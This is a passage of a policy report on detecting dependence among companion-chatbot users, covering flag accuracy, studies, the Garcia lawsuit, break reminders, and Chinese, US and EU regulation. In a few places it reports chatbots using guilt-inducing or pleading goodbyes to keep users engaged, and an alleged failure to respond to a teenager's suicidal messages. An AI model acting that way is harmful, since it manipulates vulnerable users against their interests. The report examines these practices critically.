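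Help that works creates the opposite problem, because the more harm it prevents, the less accurate the flags appear. Suppose 200 of 1,000 flagged users would have come to harm without help, and a message from the company prevents half of those cases. The records will include only 100 harmed users, so the positive predictive value will look like 10% instead of 20%.

A company could avoid this by running the rule for a few months without acting on the flags, or by contacting only a random half of the flagged users. With the random split, about 100 of the 500 people left alone would come to harm, compared with about 50 of the 500 contacted. The company could measure the flags' accuracy from the first group and the message's effect from the difference between the two. Withholding a message is defensible only while nobody knows whether it helps, and never when someone appears to be in immediate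 danger.

### Studies that have followed chatbot users

None of the published studies of chatbot users found for this report meets this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a lack of long-term studies as one limit of the evidence on AI and mental health. Most studies that follow people over time do so for about a month. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) had participants talk to a study chatbot once a week for a month. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to Replika or word games for three weeks, then checked four weeks later whether they were still using them. The ChatGPT trial and Kirk and colleagues' experiment each lasted four weeks.

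*Living with AI Companions* comes closest in length, with surveys a year apart. Its results suggest that heavy use is a poor predictor of harm. After adjustment for initial well-being, more intensive use in the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later (a standardised coefficient of −0.03). It also had an indirect association of −0.03, because intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and those who were still intensive at the second survey reported lower well-being. Even added together, these associations are far too small to identify individuals at risk.

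The study found a clearer link between heavy use and time spent with other people, but it measured both in the second survey, so either could have come first. It also used questionnaires instead of logs, measured well-being instead of dependence, and did not test a flagging rule. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, which suggests that a good deal of heavy use ends without anyone's help.

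Suh and colleagues did measure problematic use. In 2025, they surveyed people who had taken part in a five-week experiment a year earlier, and 114 of the 149 responded. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024 tended to have higher scores for problematic use in 2025 (a correlation of 0.55). Those who had given any social or escapist motive scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale than those who had given none.

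That correlation is much stronger than the 0.25 for logged use, though this may be partly because participants reported both their motives and their problematic use themselves. The team measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may already have had the problem when they described their motives. Motives barely changed over the year, so they might show who is at risk but not when problematic use is starting.

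The follow-up included few high scorers, and some of the people who matter most dropped out. The 35 who didn't return were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and more of them had reported a mental-health condition (74% versus 47%).

### What the Garcia case can show

Without a prospective study, one option is to check what the company's records showed before known tragedies. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide that February at 14. No court decided whether her allegations were true. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle to settle this and other cases. The judge then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement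 or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The table sets out some of the complaint's allegations and whether the company's own records would have contained them.

| When | Allegation | In the company's records? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | He started using Character.AI | Yes |
| May or June 2023 | He became withdrawn and left a basketball team | Only if he mentioned it |
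| August 2023 | He was having serious trouble at school | Only if he mentioned it |
| Late 2023 | He began paying for a subscription | Yes |
| November and December 2023 | He saw a therapist, who didn't know about the chatbot | Only if he mentioned it |
| Not dated | He used a new email address to open another account | Yes, but apparently as a new user |
| Not dated | He told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts | Yes |
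| February 2024 | He tried to reach the app from other devices after losing his phone | Perhaps, as new logins |

If the complaint's dates are right, he was withdrawing from other people within about ten weeks of his first session, so a rule based on his personal baseline would have had only a few weeks of data before the harm began. The new subscription came months later, so a flag based on it would have preceded his death but not the trouble at school. Whether such a flag counts as early depends on which harm the rule is meant to predict, and a company has to decide that in advance.

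The suicidal messages called for an immediate response regardless of his pattern of use, and a company can respond to such messages without a validated measure of dependence. Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, says the system failed to activate meaningful safeguards.

A rule based on this history, such as flagging any teenager who subscribes and opens a second account, would fit the case perfectly because it was derived from that case. Somebody who starts from the outcome can always find a pattern in the months before, and the complaint contains nothing about users who did the same things and were fine. If 20,000 users of an app matched the rule and ten of them came to grave harm, 1,999 of every 2,000 flags would be wrong. The case also gives little information about how many harmed users the rule would catch. Even if someone had fixed the rule beforehand, catching one case out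 of one would be compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

Cases like this are more useful for suggesting signals to test. Researchers could compare the logs of many users who came to harm with those of users who did not, matching each harmed user with several others of the same age who joined in the same month. If the harmed users were much more likely to have had second accounts beforehand, that signal would be worth including in a prospective study. Access to Character.AI's records may now depend on a new owner. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer.

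## What to do when a user is flagged, and who may look

Most people flagged from timing data alone would not be dependent, so a company's first response must be one that a contented user like Ruth wouldn't mind. The options range from redesigning the app for everybody, which singles nobody out, to calling a user's parents, and there is less evidence for the more intrusive ones.

### Changing the product for everyone

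A company can stop its chatbot from pleading when people say goodbye without knowing which users are dependent. Ruth and Desmond would lose nothing, and Kit might get to bed earlier. The change would also reach dependent users whom a screen had missed.

Removing manipulative replies to goodbyes would probably shorten sessions, since such replies kept people chatting in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. But the experiments didn't measure dependence, and the change may do little for someone who stays up because the story is good.

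### Showing people their own records

Anthropic is testing a feature that lets Claude users review their use and may prompt them to use it less, according to 9to5Mac's *Claude AI may ask you if you’re using it too much*. A summary like this leaves users to judge whether their use is unhealthy, since only they know things like whether they slept.

The choice of what to count in the summary matters, because Kit might dismiss "40 minutes a day" but not "after 1 a.m. on 11 of the last 14 nights".

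Some evidence comes from a phone app whose users cut their daily phone time from 234 to 177 minutes (cited in Keller, Roitzheim and colleagues, 2021, *A Mobile Intervention for Self-Efficacious and Goal-Directed Smartphone Use*). The app combined self-monitoring with goals and group competition, so we can't tell how much the monitoring contributed.

### Break reminders

*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trial. It randomly assigned 35 people to use Wellspent, an iPhone app that interrupts social media use, and 35 to carry on as usual. Users chose which apps they found problematic and how long they could use them before a full-screen reminder appeared, which they could dismiss. The reminders began in week 2 and were voluntary in week 3.

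| Group average | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day on the most problematic app, with reminders | 77 | 54 | 46 |
| The same, without reminders | 59 | 59 | 63 |
| Problematic social media use (1–5), with reminders | 2.58 | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| The same, without reminders | 2.79 | 2.69 | 2.77 |

Using a statistical model, the team estimated the reduction in time at about 29 minutes a day. The group with reminders started higher, so part of its fall could be a drift back towards the average. But that would not explain why it ended well below the other group. The figures come from the phones' own records, which only 45 of the 70 participants supplied.

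The main outcome was problematic use, measured with an adapted Bergen scale. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.05) until the team adjusted for characteristics such as age and sex, so the trial can't distinguish a small benefit from none. Participants did become less likely to call their smartphone use problematic, but that was a single question the team had not preregistered. Wellspent's maker is one of the listed affiliations and gave participants a year's premium account.

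The reminders reduced the time users spent, but it is unclear whether they reduced problematic use. An earlier publication from the same project found no overall effect on well-being or stress. Stress did fall among users who started with high levels of problematic smartphone use, the people screening would be trying to reach.

Users stopped within a minute after 33% of the reminders. The group received 19,522 reminders in the first week, or about 80 per person per day. Participants complained of bugs that made reminders reappear after being dismissed, and one found the interruptions annoying when using social media in moderation. The trial provides little evidence about how users would respond to a chatbot that suggests one break after two or three hours.

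ChatGPT has shown reminders of that gentler kind since August 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence* reports that OpenAI asks users during long sessions whether it is a good time for a break. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, OpenAI judges ChatGPT by return visits and not by session length, so a prompt that ends one session without preventing the next visit has little downside for the company. The prompt may also do little for users who come back too often, which OpenAI could check with a holdout group.

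Some reminders tell users that they are talking to a machine. Two researchers argue in an opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, that such messages could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. This isn't an experimental result, but it seems plausible. Desmond knows that his Replika is software, so he would learn nothing new from a reminder every evening.

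### Asking a few questions

A short questionnaire about specific problems can remove most of a timing rule's false alarms. It is less intrusive than reading conversations because the company learns only what users choose to tell it.

The invitation also needs careful wording. In an experiment by Anderson and Wood, prompting Instagram users to think of their use as an addiction lowered their sense of control over it. This matters because confidence seems to help people change.

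Keller and colleagues compared two 20-day programmes among 232 adults. One gave people daily exercises to help them use their phones in line with their goals, and the other asked them to plan at least an hour a day without the phone. Problematic use fell in both groups, and neither programme did better. There was no untreated group, and only 88 people remained at the final follow-up, so the fall may not be due to the programmes. But the exercises appeared to reduce problematic use partly by making people more confident that they could use their phones deliberately. This effect was small (0.09 points on a six-point scale). A message that lowered users' confidence might counteract it.

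A company could describe a flagged user's behavior instead of saying "You may be addicted," which will be false for most people who receive it. The message could give a count that is accurate even when the flag is wrong: "You have opened the app after 1 a.m. on 11 of the last 14 nights. Is that what you want?"

### Cooler replies and limits

The company could also make its chatbot less relationship-seeking for flagged users. Kirk and colleagues showed that warmer versions produce more attachment, but they assigned each person a version at the start, so their trial can't show what happens when a company makes a chatbot less warm after someone is attached to it. The grief that followed Replika's 2023 update suggests that doing this without warning would be a mistake. The change would affect Desmond as well as Kit, since a classifier looking for attachment would flag both.

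Limiting use raises a similar problem. Mertens and colleagues note that blocking an app can make people feel controlled and abandon the tool. Keller and colleagues cite studies in which people became lonelier or less satisfied with life after giving up a device, whereas Zhao and colleagues' volunteers became slightly less lonely without AI. These findings don't show how Kit would react to a locked account.

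Teenagers' accounts of trying to quit are another reason not to cut users off suddenly. Matt Namvarpour, who led the Drexel study of Reddit posts, says that stepping away can feel like distancing yourself from something meaningful. According to Drexel University, his team therefore recommends giving users ways to leave on their own terms, without abruptness or finality. For Kit, this might mean agreeing to a limit of 30 minutes a night, then 20, while keeping the characters and the chat history. The Drexel study did not test such a plan, but it would be easy to compare one with an immediate limit among users who had asked for help.

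Events in China may provide evidence on how people respond to suddenly losing a chatbot character. Several large platforms, including Doubao and Qwen, announced they were suspending their AI agent features shortly before new rules on companion services took effect, according to Xinhua (2026). Researchers could ask people who lost a character how they fared in the following weeks, but would have no record of how those people felt beforehand.

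### Bringing in another person

Having a person step in is the most intrusive response. China's draft rules would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, report the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make things worse. The final rules do not include the takeover requirement.

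Contacting a parent can backfire too. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a hypothetical 16-year-old whose virtual companion has been the only outlet for years of stress. Under the draft rules, a parent who thought the teenager was addicted could ask the company to delete the whole chat history, which might harm the teenager even if the parent was right about the addiction.

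Dependence usually develops over weeks, so a company has time to ask the user's permission before contacting anyone else. It should contact others without permission only when someone appears to be in serious danger, and a dependence score is not evidence of that.

### Matching the response to the flag

| Response | Who should get it | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less pressure to stay | Everyone | No flag needed |
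| Usage summary | Everyone, with an option to turn it off | The user ignores it |
| Break reminder | Users who choose one, or whose timing data look worrying | Mild annoyance |
| Short questionnaire | Users whose timing data look worrying | A wasted minute, perhaps some worry |
| Less relationship-seeking replies | Users who accept an offer of them | Desmond loses the companion he knows |
| Limit on use | Users who report harm and agree to a limit | Ruth can't finish her chapter |
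| Contact with a relative or counsellor | Users who ask for it, or are in serious danger | A breach of trust that the company can't undo |

The steps in the table are cautious because the signals are weak. A flag from timing data might be right one time in fourteen, which is enough to justify asking the user a question but not taking anything away from them. If the user then reports harm and a failed attempt to stop, the company can offer more. From the limit downwards, the steps depend mainly on the user's agreement, because no flag described so far is accurate enough to replace it.

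### China's rules on dependence

China has the most direct law on this subject. Its Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services cover AI that imitates a person's character and provides continuing emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

The draft of December 2025 contained an explicit duty to screen. Its Article 11 required providers to assess users' emotions and their "degree of dependency", while protecting privacy, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. The final text, translated in full in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), drops that wording. What remains is spread over several articles:

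- Providers must be capable of warning users about the risk of excessive dependence, and may not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service (Article 10).
- They must promptly identify safety risks to users, and must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life is clearly in danger or the user faces a serious financial loss (Article 13).
- When they find that a user shows a tendency towards excessive dependence or addiction, they must remind the user, by a pop-up or similar means, that the content comes from AI (Article 18).
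- They must also remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18).

It is debatable whether this still amounts to a duty to detect dependence. A provider could argue that it has to act only on what it happens to find, but it can hardly warn people about dependence, as it is expected to under Article 10, if it never looks. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) conclude that providers now bear a minimum responsibility to identify risks and respond. They base this on the duties concerning extreme emotion and danger, which are clearer than the one on dependence.

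The measures don't define a tendency towards dependence, though supporting standards may eventually do so. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute called for more work on these standards in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Until the standards define it, one company could flag half its users while another flags almost none, and both could claim to comply.

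The required response, a pop-up about AI-generated content, is also a poor fit for Kit. It addresses mistaking the chatbot for a human, but Kit's difficulty is stopping. The rule on leaving seems more useful. When a user asks to exit, the provider must stop promptly and may not hold the user back by continuing the conversation (Article 19). That would prohibit the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found.

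Adults face no cap on their hours. Providers must offer a minors' mode with optional time limits, and may not give minors virtual partners or relatives. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has suffered, but the authorities can also suspend a service.

### American state laws

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), in force since January 2026, doesn't mention dependence. It requires a break reminder at least every three hours, but only for users the operator knows are minors. It also requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, using "evidence-based methods" to measure them. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

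According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. The final law omits this requirement.

New York's November 2025 law requires companion products to tell users that they are talking to AI and to remind them every few hours, according to Geopolitechs' summary. Oregon and Washington passed their own laws in March 2026, both effective 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

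These two laws do mention emotional dependence, but as something the chatbot must not encourage. Oregon's requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington's requires reasonable measures against manipulative techniques. According to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, these include outputs designed to promote emotional dependence, statements that discourage breaks, and simulated loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave or delete an account. An auditor could check for most of these with test accounts, without reading any user's logs.

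The table draws on the Chinese text and on Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, for the states.

| Law | Reminders during long use | What operators must detect | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Every two hours, all users | Safety risks, including threats to life | Warn users when found |
| California | Every three hours, known minors | Suicidal thoughts | Not mentioned |
| Oregon | Every three hours, likely minors | Suicidal or self-harming thoughts or intent | Chatbot must not simulate it with minors |
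| Washington | Every three hours, or hourly for minors | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders | Chatbot must not promote it |

None of the three states requires a company to find dependent users. The reminders they require depend on continuous use, so Kit's forty minutes a night would never trigger one, even at Washington's hourly interval. Gluck points out that California's law leaves unclear how long a pause must be before the count starts again. In China, Ruth's four hours would trigger the time reminder if she spent them in one sitting, but Kit would get a pop-up only if the company found signs of dependence.

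Rules for minors can also lead companies to screen users for age. Oregon's rule applies when an operator has "reason to believe" that a user is a minor, and Gluck thinks this probably obliges companies to act on signals such as behaviour. A company might then search its logs for signs of age without having any duty to search them for signs of trouble.

### The European case against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses the problem through product design, by requiring very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do this for features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

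The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The company behind a companion app could calculate both from timestamps in an afternoon. They are too weak to identify dependent individuals reliably, but the Commission wanted TikTok to use them to assess its design, which is easier. If night use among minors rises by a fifth after a new feature is released, that is worth investigating even if nobody can say which minors are dependent.

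The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks, including at night. The Wellspent trial partly supports this criticism. Users ignored even full-screen reminders two thirds of the time, but the reminders still reduced time on the app.

These findings are not final. TikTok strongly rejected them and could face a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover (Tamsut, 2026, *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*). The Commission added preliminary findings in July on the protection of minors and in November on harmful "rabbit holes" of similar videos (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). All of these findings concern a social media platform, so they don't settle what a companion chatbot's maker must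 do.

### The privacy case against screening

A dependence flag adds new information to a user's record. Kit's record already shows that someone chatted at one in the morning, and a flag would add a company's guess about Kit's mental health. Hackers could steal that guess or a court could demand it, and most such guesses would be wrong.

Companion chats make this worse because people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. Xin Yanyan, a researcher interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), warns that companies may use such disclosures commercially. She adds that an AI that can identify emotional weak points can also exploit them to keep people talking. A flag would make such exploitation simple, since the marketing team could use it to offer Kit a half-price subscription at 1 a.m., just as a gambling operator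 could use a risk score to target bonuses.

Users who know that a classifier screens their chats for signs of dependence may also stop confiding in the chatbot. They would then lose some of the comfort they came for, and the logs would contain less evidence of dependence.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts this kind of inference because it treats information about a person's health, including mental health, as a special category. A company generally needs explicit consent, or one of a short list of other grounds, to process it. Renaming the flag an "engagement score" would probably not help if it still revealed something about the user's mental health. 段 and colleagues note that Italy's data protection authority has already fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million.

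China's measures require providers to get a user's separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. That rule could well cover training a classifier for dependence, which may make it harder to build a tool for finding the dependent users whom providers are expected to warn under the same measures.

### The cost of not looking

Refusing to look at the logs also harms people like Kit and families like the one in the Senate testimony, who discovered their son's Character.AI conversations late.

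Companies already study return visits to judge their products, and American state laws require them to detect suicidal thoughts in conversations. If a company counts a user's late-night visits as a sign of success, it would be strange for it to call them too private to check for harm. A critic could reply that this is a reason to restrict product research rather than to allow screening, and that suicide is far more urgent than dependence. Both replies have some force, so the likely benefit to the user should decide whether to screen for dependence.

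That benefit is currently uncertain. The best reminder trial, which studied social media users, reduced time spent without clearly reducing problematic use. This is enough evidence to justify showing people their own timing data, but it seems too little to justify reading everyone's conversations for signs of dependence without asking them. The case for reading conversations would be stronger if a trial showed that contacting users flagged from text prevented a good deal of harm.

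Requiring consent to screening would protect users but miss many of those in difficulty. Suppose that 3,000 of an app's 100,000 users are dependent and that only 10% of those 3,000 agree to screening. A test with 75% sensitivity would then find 225 of the 3,000, or 7.5%. A company might do better by asking at sign-up, "Would you like us to tell you if you start chatting late at night?" Users might agree then to a message that they would not welcome six months later.

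Another compromise is to calculate the signals on the user's device. Night share and failed breaks need only a list of times, so a phone could compute them and show the result only to the user. The company would then hold no flags, though it could still hold the conversations if its servers generate the replies. It also couldn't check the flags' accuracy unless volunteers shared theirs, and someone who changed phones might lose their personal baseline.

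### Who should run the screening

| Who screens | What they can see | What they can do about a flag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | All use of its own product | Change the app, send a message, offer a limit | It may earn money from the use it is judging |
| An independent auditor | Whatever a law or contract opens to it | Press for changes to the product | It depends on access and doesn't know the users |
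| Researchers with donated data | Volunteers' logs, interviews and questionnaires | Suggest sources of help | Volunteers are few and unusual |
| The user | Their own records and their life offline | Change their own habits | They may not recognise a problem |

Users are in the best position to judge a flag. Ruth can dismiss hers immediately because she knows she sleeps well. But leaving every flag to users would miss those who don't recognise that they have a problem.

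Researchers with donated data are best placed to find out which signals indicate unhealthy dependence, since they can interview consenting users and have no product to defend. But the company has to do some of the work, because it can monitor millions of users, which researchers can't, and is the only one of the four that can change the app quickly. It should keep flags from its growth and advertising teams and delete them after a fixed period.

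An auditor could test whether the company keeps that promise. Suppose users who score just above the threshold receive six promotional notifications in the following week, while those just below it receive three. The two groups are nearly alike apart from the flag, so the company would need to explain the difference. The auditor would need only scores and notification counts, not names or conversations.

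The obstacle to independent research is access to the data. China's measures prohibit providers from giving users' interaction data to third parties without clear consent unless another law allows it. This protects users from data brokers but may also shut out independent researchers. Dutch law requires online casinos to share their data for independent research. A similar duty for companion apps, limited at first to timing data without names, would let outsiders check a company's claims about its users without reading their messages.
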